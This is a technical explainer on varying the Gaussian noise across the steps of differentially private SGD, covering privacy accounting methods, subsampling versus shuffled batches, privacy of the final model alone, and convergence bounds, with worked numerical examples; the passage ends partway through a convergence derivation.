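# Varying the Gaussian noise across the steps of differentially private optimisation

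## Gradient descent with added noise and a fixed privacy budget

Differentially private optimisation trains a model on data about people, with a mathematical guarantee that limits how much the finished model can reveal about any one of them. The usual method adds random Gaussian (bell-shaped) noise at every training step. The designer decides in advance the total privacy loss allowed for the run, called the privacy budget. The budget limits how little noise the run can use, but the designer still has to choose how to divide the budget among the steps.

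Language models show both the benefit of the guarantee and the loss of quality that comes with it. An ordinary model can memorise passages of its training text, including personal details, and reproduce them word for word. *VaultGemma* (2025) describes a one-billion-parameter language model that a Google team trained with added noise from the beginning. The team detected no memorised text in it, whereas every ordinary model in the Gemma family had some. On HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test of common sense, the private model scored 39 and an ordinary Gemma model of the same size scored 61. The team judged the private model's overall quality to be about the same as that of non-private models from five years earlier.

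*Fundamental Limitations of Favorable Privacy-Utility Guarantees for DP-SGD* (2026) counts the noise itself among the dominant sources of that loss of accuracy. *Re-examining low-rank adaptation for private LLM fine-tuning* (2025) isolated the effect of noise on RoBERTa language models in two text-classification tasks. Adding noise to a run that already limited the size of each example's gradient slowed training, and for some pairs of model and task a substantial gap remained in the final loss.

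### The private gradient step

Gradient descent is the standard way to fit such models. A model has adjustable numbers, its parameters θ, and a loss L(θ), which is the average penalty for its wrong predictions on the training examples. The gradient ∇L(θ) is the vector pointing in the direction in which the loss rises fastest. Each step moves the parameters a little way in the opposite direction:

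θ ← θ − η ∇L(θ)

The learning rate η sets the size of each step. Large models are trained with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which estimates the gradient at each step from a random batch of examples.

The gradient depends on the training records, so every step carries some information about them into the model. One could train normally and add noise only to the finished parameters. Abadi, McMahan and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy*, rejected this for neural networks, because in general nobody has a tight bound on how strongly the final parameters depend on one record, and noise sized for the worst case would ruin the model. They put the noise inside the training loop. Their algorithm, DP-SGD, remains the usual choice, and each of its steps runs as follows:

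1. Draw a random batch of about b examples and compute the gradient of each example separately.
2. Clip each gradient to the clipping norm C: if its length ‖g‖ exceeds C, multiply it by C/‖g‖, and otherwise leave it alone.
3. Add up the clipped gradients and divide by b.
4. Add to every coordinate of this average an independent Gaussian number with mean zero and standard deviation σC/b.
5. Move the parameters against the noisy average, with learning rate η.

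The clipping in step 2 makes the noise in step 4 effective. A neural network's gradient has no known upper limit, so without clipping a single unusual record could shift the average by any amount, and no finite noise would be sure to hide it. After clipping, no record contributes a vector longer than C. Engineers often clip gradients in ordinary training too, where clipping the average is usually enough, but differential privacy requires the limit to hold for each example.

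### What a step costs

Differential privacy compares what a procedure would do on two neighbouring datasets, D and D′, which differ in one record. A randomised procedure M satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy if, for every such pair and every set S of possible outputs,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

One person's record can multiply the probability of any outcome by at most e^ε, apart from a small allowance δ. This factor is about 1.1 for ε = 0.1, about 7.4 for ε = 2 and about 22,000 for ε = 10. *How to DP-fy ML* (2023), a practical guide, gives ε ≤ 10 as the usual relaxed standard in deep learning. It recommends a δ far below one divided by the number of records, because in the worst case a procedure could expose each record with probability δ. VaultGemma's guarantee has ε ≤ 2 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰, and each protected record is a sequence of 1,024 tokens (words or pieces of words).

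A single noisy gradient satisfies a guarantee of this kind. Updating the parameters with it does not weaken the guarantee, because no further calculation on an already noisy result can. The next step, however, uses the records again. Someone who saw a hundred independently noised measurements of the same gradient could average them and cut the noise to a tenth. In training the gradient changes from step to step, but successive noisy gradients still carry related information about the same people, so the privacy losses accumulate. In the simplest bound, the ε values of all the steps add up, and so do the δ values. Sharper methods give smaller totals for the same noise. The method that turns the noise of a whole run into one overall guarantee is called an accountant. With any accountant, a fixed total means that less noise in one step requires more noise in others, or fewer steps.

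### Two ways to lower the noise

The sensitivity is the most that one person's record can change the quantity being released. For the average of b clipped gradients, it is C/b if neighbouring datasets differ by adding or removing a record, and 2C/b if they differ by replacing one, because the new gradient can point exactly opposite to the old one. The noise multiplier σ is the standard deviation of the noise divided by the sensitivity. The absolute noise is the standard deviation of the noise added to the gradient, which equals σ times the sensitivity. For example, VaultGemma's multiplier of 0.614 and expected batch of 517,989 sequences give an absolute noise of roughly 1.2 millionths of C in each coordinate.

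Papers use different conventions, so their noise levels are easy to misread. Abadi and colleagues add noise of σC/b, while Biccari and Song (2026), in *When to spend privacy*, use the replacement convention and add 2Cσ/b, twice as much. In *Re-examining low-rank adaptation for private LLM fine-tuning*, plain σ is the absolute noise. *How to DP-fy ML* warns that some authors report a σ that already includes the clipping norm, which gives wrong answers if entered into a privacy accountant.

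With the batch size fixed, a designer can reduce the absolute noise by lowering σ or C. Only lowering σ increases the privacy loss, because the DP-SGD accountant calculates that loss from σ, and C scales the noise afterwards. *Lap2* (2026) sets out this separation explicitly.

*Understanding Gradient Clipping in Private SGD* (Chen, Wu and Hong, 2020) includes an example with three data points, −3, −3 and 9, and a model that is a single number x. The loss is half the squared distance from x to a data point, averaged over the three points. Each example's gradient is x minus its data point, so the average gradient is x − 1 and the optimum is x = 1, the mean of the data. At the optimum, the three gradients are 4, 4 and −8, which sum to zero.

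Suppose that every step uses all three examples and that a missing record counts as a zero gradient, so that the sensitivity is C/3. With C = 8 and σ = 1.5 the absolute noise is 4. Halving either factor brings it down to 2:

| Setting | C | σ | Absolute noise | Relative privacy cost per step | Where descent without noise settles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 8 | 1.5 | 4 | 1 | x = 1 |
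| Halve the multiplier | 8 | 0.75 | 2 | 4 | x = 1 |
| Halve the clipping norm | 4 | 1.5 | 2 | 1 | x = −1 |

Halving the noise multiplier leaves the target unchanged, but the step then uses four times as much of the privacy budget under zero-concentrated differential privacy (zCDP), a privacy measure whose losses add up across steps. Halving the clipping norm C uses no extra budget, provided the designer picks C without consulting the private data, but it changes the gradient. At x = 1 the clipped gradients are now 4, 4 and −4. Their average is 4/3, so descent moves x away from the optimum until it reaches −1. With C = 1, the value in Chen and colleagues' example, descent ends at −2.5, close to the two identical points and far from the mean.

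Chen and colleagues' second example has two data points, −3 and 3. With C = 1, the clipped gradients cancel at every x between −2 and 2, so descent can stop anywhere in that interval even though the optimum is 0. More generally, clipped SGD may never get closer than a certain distance to a point where the true gradient is zero. *Almost Sure Convergence Analysis of Stochastic Gradient Methods with Clipping* (2026) starts from an earlier result that this distance depends on the variance of the gradients and the clipping threshold.

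In practice the bias is often milder than these examples suggest. Chen and colleagues proved that it disappears when the example gradients spread symmetrically around the true one, and on two real datasets they found that the gradients became nearly symmetric soon after training began. In ordinary training of ResNet18, an image-recognition network, gradients typically shrink over time. *DC-SGD* (2025) infers that a clipping norm well chosen at the start later clips almost nothing but still sets the size of the noise, which is a reason to lower C as training goes on. Some methods therefore let C follow a chosen quantile of the current gradient lengths. *Understanding Practical Optimization in Machine Learning* (2026) points out that the choice of quantile then trades clipping bias against privacy noise. If a run's absolute noise falls over time, the run may have spent more privacy on its later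 steps, lowered C, or both.

### Which steps should get less noise?

A fixed privacy budget still leaves a choice of noise schedule, the sequence of multipliers σ_t for steps t = 1, 2 and so on. An accountant determines whether a schedule stays within the budget but, as Biccari and Song stress, not which of the many schedules with the same total privacy loss will give the best model. These schedules can give different results because later steps can shrink or enlarge the effect of noise added earlier. In *Differentially Private Model Publishing for Deep Learning*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2019) gave a related reason for varying the noise. The guarantee that matters to the people in the data covers the published model, so the privacy loss of any single step matters much less than the total.

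Most practitioners have kept the noise constant across steps. Abadi and colleagues noted that C and σ could both vary by step, but held them constant in their experiments. The VaultGemma team list one noise multiplier for a run of 100,000 steps. *Dynamic Privacy Budget Allocation Improves Data Efficiency of Differentially Private Gradient Descent* (2021) appeared when an equal split of the privacy budget was the widely used default, but its conclusion pointed to growing evidence that unequal schedules could do better.

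The case for unequal noise goes back to Lee and Kifer (2018), in *Concentrated Differentially Private Gradient Descent with Adaptive per-Iteration Privacy Budget*. They had two objections to splitting the budget equally across steps. First, it makes accuracy depend heavily on the number of steps chosen in advance. With too few, training stops well short of the optimum, and with too many, each step gets so small a share of the budget that the noise overwhelms the gradient. Second, gradients are large early in training, so a rough measurement is enough to find a good direction, but near the optimum they are small and the same noise can overwhelm them. Lee and Kifer concluded that large gradients should get a smaller share of the budget and small gradients a larger one, and they built an algorithm that adjusts the shares during training.

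They illustrated the problem with one run of noisy gradient descent on Adult, a dataset of US census records from which a logistic regression model predicts whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. The root-mean-square length of the noise vector was 0.501 at every step. Selected steps of the run follow, with the ratio of noise to gradient worked out from their figures:

| Step | Length of true gradient | Length of noisy gradient | Noise ÷ true gradient | Loss |
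|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.726 | 0.913 | 0.7 | 0.693 |
| 1 | 0.206 | 0.524 | 2.4 | 0.536 |
| 2 | 0.159 | 0.546 | 3.2 | 0.464 |
| 4 | 0.097 | 0.507 | 5.2 | 0.419 |
| 5 | 0.141 | 0.523 | 3.6 | 0.411 |
| 7 | 0.062 | 0.536 | 8.0 | 0.382 |
| 10 | 0.052 | 0.516 | 9.6 | 0.375 |

The true gradient shrank to a fourteenth of its starting length, with one rebound at step 5, so constant noise became much larger relative to it. The loss still fell at every step, even when the noise was nearly ten times as long as the gradient. Lee and Kifer used the run to argue that comparing the two lengths is a poor test of whether a noisy gradient is still useful.

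The noise spreads evenly over the model's roughly 124 parameters, so its standard deviation along any one direction is only about 0.045. At step 10 the true gradient is slightly larger, at 0.052, so a noisy gradient still points downhill in roughly seven cases out of eight. But a downhill step lowers the loss only if it is short enough, because the noise in the other directions also moves the parameters.

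Both patterns also appear outside logistic regression. The gradient norm and the loss both fell over twelve epochs (passes through the data) of private language-model training in *NoEsis* (2025). In *Spectral Gradient Orthogonalization Improves Differentially Private Training at Scale* (2026), the signal-to-noise ratio of private gradients with batches of 4,096 was 1.75 on the image set CIFAR-10 and only 0.20 on the harder CIFAR-100. But in *On Optimal Hyperparameters for Differentially Private Deep Transfer Learning* (2025), the gradients of individual examples tended to be longer when a small image model was trained under a stricter ε. Lee and Kifer's table gives the length of the average gradient, which can be zero even when the individual gradients are not. In the three-number problem, the individual gradients have lengths 4, 4 and 8 at the point where their average is zero. Still, the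 shift is a reason for caution about assuming that the average gradient shrinks in the same way at every privacy level.

The Adult run is weak evidence for giving late steps less noise. It is a single run, and Lee and Kifer do not state its step size or privacy budget, or compare it with a run that used a different allocation. Nor do they give the loss that the descent would have reached without noise, so the loss may have flattened towards the end because of the noise or because the model was close to its optimum. The losses could also count against reducing late noise, because 72% of the total fall came in the first two updates and only 2% in the last three. The steps with the worst ratio of noise to gradient had the least left to gain, and making them more accurate within the fixed budget would have meant adding more noise to the steps that reduced the loss most.

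## What unequal noise costs under composition accounting

For a fixed privacy guarantee, adding less noise in late steps requires adding more in early ones, and composition accounting determines how much more. When every step uses all the data, a few lines of algebra give the exact amount. When each step uses a random batch, the extra noise needed to offset a very quiet step grows much faster as that step gets quieter.

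### The price of a single step

Someone who sees the output y of a randomised procedure can ask how strongly it points to the dataset D rather than to its neighbour D′. The privacy loss measures this:

Z = ln( p_D(y) / p_D′(y) )

Here p_D(y) is the probability density of y when the data are D. Roughly speaking, (ε, δ)-differential privacy requires that Z exceed ε with probability at most δ. Bun and Steinke (2016), in *Concentrated Differential Privacy*, put a limit on the whole distribution of Z instead. A procedure satisfies ρ-zCDP if, for every pair of neighbouring datasets and every number α greater than 1,

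E[e^((α−1)Z)] ≤ e^((α−1)αρ)

where E averages over the outputs that D produces. This makes Z behave, at worst, like a Gaussian variable with mean ρ and variance 2ρ. The number α is the order, and a higher order gives more weight to rare outputs that reveal a lot.

Now take one noisy gradient step with sensitivity Δ and noise multiplier σ, so that the absolute noise is σΔ. In the worst case the gradients under D and D′ lie a full Δ apart. Only the noise along the line between them matters to the observer, so the problem has one dimension. Put the gradient under D′ at 0 and the gradient under D at Δ. The logarithm of the ratio of the two bell curves is

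Z = (2Δy − Δ²) / (2σ²Δ²)

Under D, y has mean Δ and standard deviation σΔ, so Z is Gaussian with mean 1/(2σ²) and variance 1/σ². For a Gaussian variable with mean m and variance v, the average of e^(kZ) is e^(km + k²v/2). Setting k = α − 1 gives the exponent

(α−1)/(2σ²) + (α−1)²/(2σ²) = (α−1)α/(2σ²)

which matches the definition with ρ = 1/(2σ²). The match is exact at every order, so zCDP wastes nothing on a single Gaussian step. Δ has cancelled, which is why the clipping norm does not affect the price.

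### Why the prices add up

Suppose an observer sees the outputs of two steps, y₁ and y₂. The privacy loss of the pair is Z₁ + Z₂, where Z₂ compares the second output under D and D′ given the same y₁. Clipping caps the sensitivity of the second step whatever model the first step produced, so for every possible y₁ the average of e^((α−1)Z₂) is at most e^((α−1)αρ₂). That bound is a constant and comes out of the average over y₁. What remains is the product of the two bounds, and the exponents add. Repeating the argument over T steps gives a total charge of

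ρ = Σ 1/(2σ_t²)

The argument requires each σ_t to be the same under D and D′. This holds if the designer fixes the schedule without looking at the private data, for example by using public data or a formula. The schedule then reveals nothing about the private data, and the sum is the total privacy loss. Biccari and Song proved that the same holds for a schedule drawn at random, if the draw does not depend on the data and every possible draw stays within the budget. If the designer uses the private data to choose the schedule, the total must also include the privacy loss from that choice.

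### A budget of ε = 4 over 100 steps

To turn ρ into an ε, Bun and Steinke bounded the probability that Z exceeds ε. Markov's inequality gives Pr[Z > ε] ≤ e^((α−1)(αρ−ε)) for any order α. The best order is (ε + ρ)/(2ρ), which makes the bound e^(−(ε−ρ)²/(4ρ)). Setting this equal to δ and solving for ε gives

ε = ρ + 2√(ρ ln(1/δ))

and, in the other direction,

ρ = (√(ε + ln(1/δ)) − √ln(1/δ))²

For a privacy budget of ε = 4 and δ = 10⁻⁸, ln(1/δ) is 18.42, so ρ = (4.735 − 4.292)², which is 0.1963 after rounding down to stay within the budget. A uniform schedule of 100 full-batch steps uses 0.001963 per step, so σ is about 16.0. Raising σ to 20 for the first 50 steps uses 1/800 per step, or 0.0625 in total. That leaves 0.1338 for the other 50 steps, so their σ must be about 13.7.

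| Schedule | σ, steps 1–50 | σ, steps 51–100 | Charge, steps 1–50 | Charge, steps 51–100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 16.0 | 16.0 | 0.098 | 0.098 |
| Falling | 20 | 13.7 | 0.0625 | 0.134 |

The falling schedule raises the noise variance of each early step by 145, from 255 to 400 in units of the squared sensitivity, but lowers that of each late step by only 68, to 187. It therefore helps only if a unit of noise variance in the second half of the run does more than 2.1 times as much damage to the final model as a unit in the first half. For the same total privacy loss, any non-uniform schedule adds more noise variance over the run than the uniform one.

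These multipliers are far lower than simply adding ε values would require. Splitting the budget equally over 100 steps gives each step ε = 0.04 and δ = 10⁻¹⁰, and the standard formula for one Gaussian step, σ = √(2 ln(1.25/δ))/ε, then gives a multiplier of about 170.

The conversion slightly overestimates ε, and Bun and Steinke gave a tighter version that turns ρ = 0.1963 into ε = 3.97. Full-batch steps have an exact answer, because Gaussian privacy losses add up to a Gaussian and the whole run is therefore as private as one step whose 1/σ² equals the sum of all the 1/σ_t². *Numerical Composition of Differential Privacy* (Gopi, Lee and Wutschitz, 2021) quotes the exact trade-off between ε and δ for such a step, which gives ε ≈ 3.46 in this example. The overestimate does not favour either schedule in the table, because the exact answer also depends only on the sum. A designer can therefore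 compare full-batch schedules using zCDP and convert to ε at the end.

### Random batches make quiet steps expensive

Choosing a step's batch at random and keeping its membership secret reduces the step's privacy loss, an effect called subsampling amplification. If a person's record has a 1% chance of being in the batch, then 99% of the time the step reveals nothing about that person. The analysis usually assumes Poisson sampling, in which each record enters each batch independently with probability p.

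zCDP cannot register this saving. Yu and colleagues showed that sampling lowers the left-hand side of the zCDP condition only at low orders. In their example, with p = 0.01 and σ = 4, the cost measured at each order is close to zero up to α = 147 and then rises at the same rate as without sampling. The turning point has a simple explanation. Sampling can discount the logarithmic cost by at most about ln(1/p), which is 4.6 here, and at α = 147 the unsampled cost α/(2σ²) reaches 4.6. A definition that covers every order therefore ends up at the unsampled price. The sum of 1/(2σ_t²) is still a valid guarantee for sampled training, but it ignores the sampling. Biccari and Song use it in this way and treat the composition of each batch as public.

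Du, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamic Differential-Privacy Preserving SGD*, derived a formula for unequal noise that does count the saving. It uses Gaussian differential privacy, which describes a guarantee by a single number μ. Telling D from D′ is then as hard as telling a bell curve centred at 0 from one centred at μ, both with standard deviation 1. A full-batch step has μ_t = 1/σ_t. For sampled steps, the total is approximately

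μ_tot = p √( Σ (e^(μ_t²) − 1) )

The exponential comes from the variance of the privacy loss in a single step. If the record were certainly in the batch, the ratio of the two Gaussian densities would be L = e^(μy − μ²/2). When the record is sampled with probability p, the ratio becomes 1 + p(L − 1), and its logarithm is close to p(L − 1) for small p. If the record is absent, y is a standard Gaussian, L averages 1 and L² averages e^(μ²), so the privacy loss has variance of about p²(e^(μ²) − 1). Over many steps the variances add, and the total loss is close to Gaussian.

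The price of a step is therefore e^(μ_t²) − 1 rather than μ_t²:

| σ_t | μ_t | μ_t² | e^(μ_t²) − 1 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.0625 | 0.0645 | 1.03 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.28 | 1.14 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.72 | 1.72 |
| 0.67 | 1.5 | 2.25 | 8.5 | 3.8 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 4 | 53.6 | 13.4 |

When noise is high, the per-step privacy terms for subsampled and full-batch training nearly agree, so noise can be traded between steps at almost the same rate as with full batches. As noise falls, the subsampled term grows rapidly. At σ = 0.5, the record shifts the output by two standard deviations of the noise. If the record is in the batch, the output often reveals it, so uncertainty about the batch no longer provides much protection. VaultGemma's noise multiplier of 0.614 is well inside this low-noise region, and its subsampled term is five times the full-batch term, μ_t².

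Schedules that end with very little noise use much more of the privacy budget under the sampled rule than under the full-batch rule. Suppose a run uses σ = 1 throughout and the designer wants σ = 0.5 for the last tenth of the steps. Under the full-batch rule, that tenth would use 40% of the budget, and the other steps would need σ = 1.22. Under the sampled rule, the last tenth would use three times the entire budget. If it were limited to 40%, its σ could fall only to 0.70.

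Du and colleagues' growing-μ_t schedule raises μ_t by a constant factor at every step, and in their experiments the last μ_t could be up to ten times the first. If μ_t starts at 0.2 and ends at 2, the last step uses about 1,300 times as much of the privacy budget as the first, against 100 times under the full-batch rule. Their convergence theorem does not cover values of μ_t this large. It fits the noise to the budget by replacing the exponential with 2μ_t², which is linear in μ_t², and this requires μ_t to be at most 1.

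Lowering the clipping norm instead avoids the steep part of the curve. Du and colleagues used this method both alone and combined with growing-μ_t, so any gain from the combination is weak evidence about the effect of unequal multipliers.

### Which accountants accept unequal steps

The central-limit formula is one of several ways to price a sampled run with a varying σ_t. They differ in the direction of their errors:

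| Accountant | What it adds up | Error in the reported ε |
|---|---|---|
| zCDP sum | 1/(2σ_t²) | Overstates sampled runs heavily |
| Rényi | A cost at each of many orders α | Overstates |
| Central limit | e^(μ_t²) − 1 | Can understate |
| Numerical | The full distribution of the privacy loss | Upper and lower bounds, nearly equal |

A Rényi accountant, such as the moments accountant of Abadi and colleagues, computes the Rényi divergence of each step at a list of orders, adds up the steps at each order, and converts the totals to ε at whichever order gives the smallest value. It captures the privacy gain from sampling because it doesn't need a bound that holds at every order up to infinity. It can handle steps with unequal noise, but the conversion loses some precision. *How Private are DP-SGD Implementations?* (Chua, Ghazi and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with σ = 0.5, 10,000 steps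 and δ = 10⁻⁶, where a Rényi accountant gives ε < 3.43 and a numerical one gives ε < 1.96.

Yu and colleagues offered a simpler Rényi rule for planning. It counts p²/σ_t² of privacy loss per step but holds only up to a maximum order that depends on the noise. For p = 0.01, the maximum is about 52 when σ = 4 and about 5.6 when σ = 1. In a run with unequal noise, the lowest maximum applies to every step, so a few low-noise steps can spoil the conversion for the whole run. Yu and colleagues also found that an earlier derivation had dropped a term, so the rule now rests on numerical checks. They recommend the moments accountant for a provable guarantee.

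The central-limit formula can report more privacy than the run provides. Gopi and colleagues found that with p = 0.001, σ = 0.8 and δ = 10⁻⁷, it significantly understated ε, while the Rényi accountant significantly overstated it. In response, Du and colleagues plotted both for their own schedules. They placed the true privacy loss between the two curves and judged the gap small, particularly under strict privacy budgets. The formula relies on averaging over many steps with small individual losses, so it is least reliable when a schedule puts much of the privacy budget into a few low-noise steps at the end.

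Numerical accountants avoid the choice between overstating and understating the total privacy loss. They put the distribution of each step's privacy loss on a fine grid and combine the grids by convolution, which gives the distribution of the sum and is quick to compute with the fast Fourier transform. Koskela and Honkela (2021) extended the method to unequal steps in *Computing Differential Privacy Guarantees for Heterogeneous Compositions Using FFT* and tested it on falling noise. In one test p was 0.02 and σ fell linearly from 3.0 to 2.0. In another p was 0.01 and σ fell from 3.0 to 2.5. At the same ε, for δ between 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁴, the numerical method allowed about 1.5 times as many steps as a Rényi-based accountant.

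The choice of accountant can affect the privacy bound more than the noise schedule does. Koskela and Honkela's numerical bound for noise falling from 3.0 to 2.5 was lower than a newer Rényi accountant's bound for noise held at 3.0 throughout. If an experiment uses one accountant for a falling schedule and another for a uniform schedule, a gain that came from the accountant could be mistaken for an effect of the schedule.

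The extra precision takes more computing time, especially when the steps are unequal. The running time of Gopi and colleagues' algorithm grows roughly as √k for k identical steps and as k^1.5 for k different ones. Du and colleagues set the noise with a formula to avoid this burden, since a designer has to find a whole sequence of σ_t that meets a privacy budget rather than check one sequence. They fix the shape of the schedule and find its starting level by binary search, which works because the total privacy loss changes monotonically with that level. The same search could use a numerical accountant, but it would have to run the accountant once per guess. Schedules that change σ only a few times are much faster to check, because Koskela and Honkela's method transforms each distinct noise level once and then raises the result to a power.

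*An information theorist's tour of differential privacy* (2025) describes a saddle-point accountant that gets precise bounds without a full convolution by shifting the privacy-loss distribution before applying the central limit theorem.

### Shuffled batches cost more than sampled ones

All the privacy losses given above for sampled batches assume Poisson sampling, but standard software shuffles the dataset, cuts it into equal batches and goes through them in order, so each record appears exactly once per epoch. Yu and colleagues pointed out that several implementations of DP-SGD shuffled their data but reported the guarantee for random sampling. For a run of 400 epochs with batches of 1% of the data, σ = 6 and δ = 10⁻⁵, their accounting for shuffled batches gave ε = 21.5. For random sampling, their approximate rule gave 2.37 and the moments accountant gave 1.67.

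The higher figure comes from a different addition rule. Within an epoch, a record affects only one batch, so the epoch's privacy loss is that of a single step, 1/(2σ²), and the losses of the epochs add up. If the noise varies within an epoch, the epoch's loss is that of its least noisy step, because the record might land in that batch. Yu and colleagues originally published this rule with the average loss instead of the maximum, and later corrected it. The error did not affect their experiments, which change the noise only between epochs. A designer who shuffles should also change the noise only between epochs, since lowering σ for part of an epoch increases the privacy loss as much as lowering it for all of it. The steep exponential increase in privacy loss does not apply to shuffled runs under this rule, but only because the rule does not count the privacy gained by keeping the shuffle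 secret.

The figure of 21.5 is an upper bound, and one could hope that a better proof would bring it down close to the sampled figure. Chua, Ghazi and colleagues showed that in some settings no proof can. They considered one epoch of 10,000 steps with δ = 10⁻⁶ and computed a floor under the privacy loss of shuffled batches:

| σ | Poisson sampling | Shuffled batches |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | ε < 1.96 | ε > 10.99 |
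| 1.3 | ε < 0.031 | ε > 0.26 |

With batches in a fixed order that everyone knows, the figure for σ = 0.5 is 10.997, so shuffling gives almost no protection at that noise level. The weakness comes from the equal batch sizes. An observer who knows how everyone else's records behave can predict the output of a batch that holds only those records, and the batches that match the prediction help to locate the one that holds the remaining person's record. Poisson sampling draws each batch independently, so the other batches give no such clue.

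In *Scalable DP-SGD*, Chua, Kumar and colleagues (2024) extended the lower bounds to several epochs and still found a substantial gap. They also built a way to run Poisson sampling on large datasets with parallel computation, but *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD* (2026) reports that many large-scale implementations still use shuffling for efficiency. *Fundamental Limitations of Favorable Privacy-Utility Guarantees for DP-SGD* reports that, in the worst case, the two schemes obey the same basic limits on privacy and accuracy up to constant factors, but a factor of five in ε matters a great deal to a particular run.

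Poisson sampling is not the best scheme either, because by chance it can use one person's record far more often than expected, especially in a short run. *Leveraging Randomness in Model and Data Partitioning for Privacy Amplification* (2025) compares it with a scheme that uses each record in exactly k steps, chosen at random. With 4 uses in 10 steps and σ = 2, the fixed-count scheme gave the better guarantee at high orders. Poisson sampling is still more practical for unequal noise because it samples each step independently, so an accountant can compute the privacy loss of each step from its own σ_t and combine the results.

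### When the trainer publishes only the last model

The proof that the steps' privacy charges add assumes that an observer sees the output of every step, as if the trainer published every intermediate model. Most trainers publish only the last. Withholding the others cannot weaken the guarantee, so the sum is still valid. Biccari and Song state the same total for both cases and note that it may not be the smallest valid total when the trainer releases only the final model.

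A simple problem shows how large the overcharge can be. Take the squared-distance loss of the three-number problem, and suppose that the data lie in a bounded region, so that training needs no clipping and replacing one record shifts the average gradient by at most Δ. With full batches and learning rate η, each step keeps a fraction γ = 1 − η of any earlier difference between two runs, and the same fraction of any earlier noise. After T steps, a replaced record has moved the final model by at most ηΔ Σγ^(T−t). The noise left in the final model has variance η²Δ² Σγ^(2(T−t))σ_t². The final model is then a single Gaussian release, with charge

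ρ_last = (Σγ^(T−t))² / (2 Σγ^(2(T−t))σ_t²)

Summing over the steps gives ε = 4 for both 100-step schedules from the worked example. For the final model alone, with η = 0.1, the uniform schedule has ρ = 0.037 and ε = 1.7, and the falling schedule has ρ = 0.051 and ε = 2.0. The falling schedule leaves 27% less noise variance in the final model but makes that model less private.

Solving the formula for the noise variance gives η²Δ²(Σγ^(T−t))²/(2ρ_last), which contains no σ_t. In this problem, every schedule with the same guarantee for the last model therefore leaves the same amount of noise in it. The falling schedule has an advantage only because the sum includes privacy loss for intermediate models that nobody sees. The trainer could do equally well by training without noise and adding noise once at the end, an approach that Abadi and colleagues rejected for neural networks.

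For more general problems, researchers have proved upper bounds rather than exact answers. *Differential Privacy of Gradient Descent on Perturbed Objectives* (2026) compares two lines of work. Feldman and colleagues began the first in 2018 with privacy amplification by iteration. If no update moves any two models further apart, later noise hides the differences that earlier steps created. For losses with bounded gradients, the certified privacy loss rises with the number of steps and then levels off. The second line tracks how the privacy loss changes during the run. For smooth and strongly convex (bowl-shaped) losses, the privacy loss approaches a ceiling exponentially fast. Under the additive sum, by contrast, every extra step at a given σ adds the same amount to the privacy loss.

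These methods can accommodate unequal noise, at least in principle. The version of amplification by iteration in *Mitigating Privacy-Utility Trade-off in Decentralized Federated Learning via f-Differential Privacy* (2025) allows a different noise distribution at each step. However, *Mixing Times and Privacy Analysis for the Projected Langevin Algorithm* (2025), which combines sampling with iteration for convex losses, requires absolute noise above 8√2·L/b, where L is the bound on the length of each example's gradient and b is the batch size. Relative to a sensitivity of 2L/b, this is a noise multiplier above about 5.7, which rules out the low-noise final steps that decreasing schedules often use.

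Neural networks have non-convex losses, for which the results are mixed. *Privacy Amplification in Differentially Private Zeroth-Order Optimization with Hidden States* (2025) cites one paper that finds no amplification for DP-SGD with non-convex losses, even when the intermediate models stay hidden, and another that finds the privacy loss might still level off. Chien and Li (2025) obtained privacy bounds for the last model under some non-convex losses by assuming a limit on how abruptly the gradient can change. A designer who cannot verify such conditions for a network has to count the privacy loss of every step when choosing the noise schedule.

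## Convergence proofs: why noise in late steps does more damage

The falling schedule in the 100-step example helps only if noise does enough extra damage late in the run. Convergence proofs estimate this damage by bounding how far the final loss can lie above its minimum. In these bounds, each step's noise has an influence weight w_t, which measures how much that noise raises the bound. In *Dynamic Privacy Budget Allocation Improves Data Efficiency of Differentially Private Gradient Descent*, Hong, Wang and Zhou proved a bound whose weights grow geometrically towards the end of the run.

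### Two conditions on the loss

The proof needs two conditions on the shape of the loss. A loss L is M-smooth if, for every pair of parameter vectors x and y,

L(y) ≤ L(x) + ∇L(x)·(y − x) + (M/2)‖y − x‖²

The gradient at x gives a linear estimate of the loss at y, and the last term limits how far the true loss can rise above that estimate. M therefore limits how sharply the loss can curve upwards.

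The Polyak-Łojasiewicz (PL) condition requires a number m > 0 such that, for every θ,

‖∇L(θ)‖² ≥ 2m (L(θ) − L*)

where L* is the minimum of the loss. The gradient can then vanish only at the minimum. A loss can have several minimisers and need not be convex, provided it has no flat spot higher up. All smooth, strongly convex losses satisfy the condition. The convex function x⁴ does not, because near zero its squared gradient shrinks faster than its value. Menart, Ullah and colleagues (2023), in *Differentially Private Non-Convex Optimization under the KL Condition with Optimal Rates*, cite a growing literature showing that large neural networks satisfy a generalisation of the PL condition in a number of scenarios.

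The example below uses the loss ½(x₁² + 0.1x₂²), a bowl ten times steeper in one direction than in the other. Here M = 1 and m = 0.1, so the condition number κ = M/m is 10.

Hong and colleagues also assume that the norm of an example's gradient never exceeds G, so the average over N records has sensitivity G/N and the algorithm needs no clipping.

### How later steps shrink earlier noise

Take a full-batch step with learning rate 1/M. The model moves against ∇L(θ_t) + n_t, where n_t is Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ_tG/N in each of the d parameters. Putting this move into the smoothness inequality gives

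L(θ_{t+1}) ≤ L(θ_t) − ‖∇L(θ_t)‖²/(2M) + ‖n_t‖²/(2M)

At this learning rate, the terms that multiply the gradient by the noise cancel. The gradient lowers the loss, the noise raises it, and the average of ‖n_t‖² is dG²σ_t²/N². The PL condition puts a floor under the gradient's contribution. Writing E_t for the expected excess loss, L(θ_t) − L*, we get

E_{t+1} ≤ γE_t + dG²σ_t²/(2MN²), with γ = 1 − m/M

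The contraction factor γ multiplies everything that was in E_t, including the damage from earlier noise. Applying the inequality T times gives the bound of Hong and colleagues:

final excess loss ≤ γ^T E_0 + (dG²/(2MN²)) Σ γ^(T−t) σ_t²

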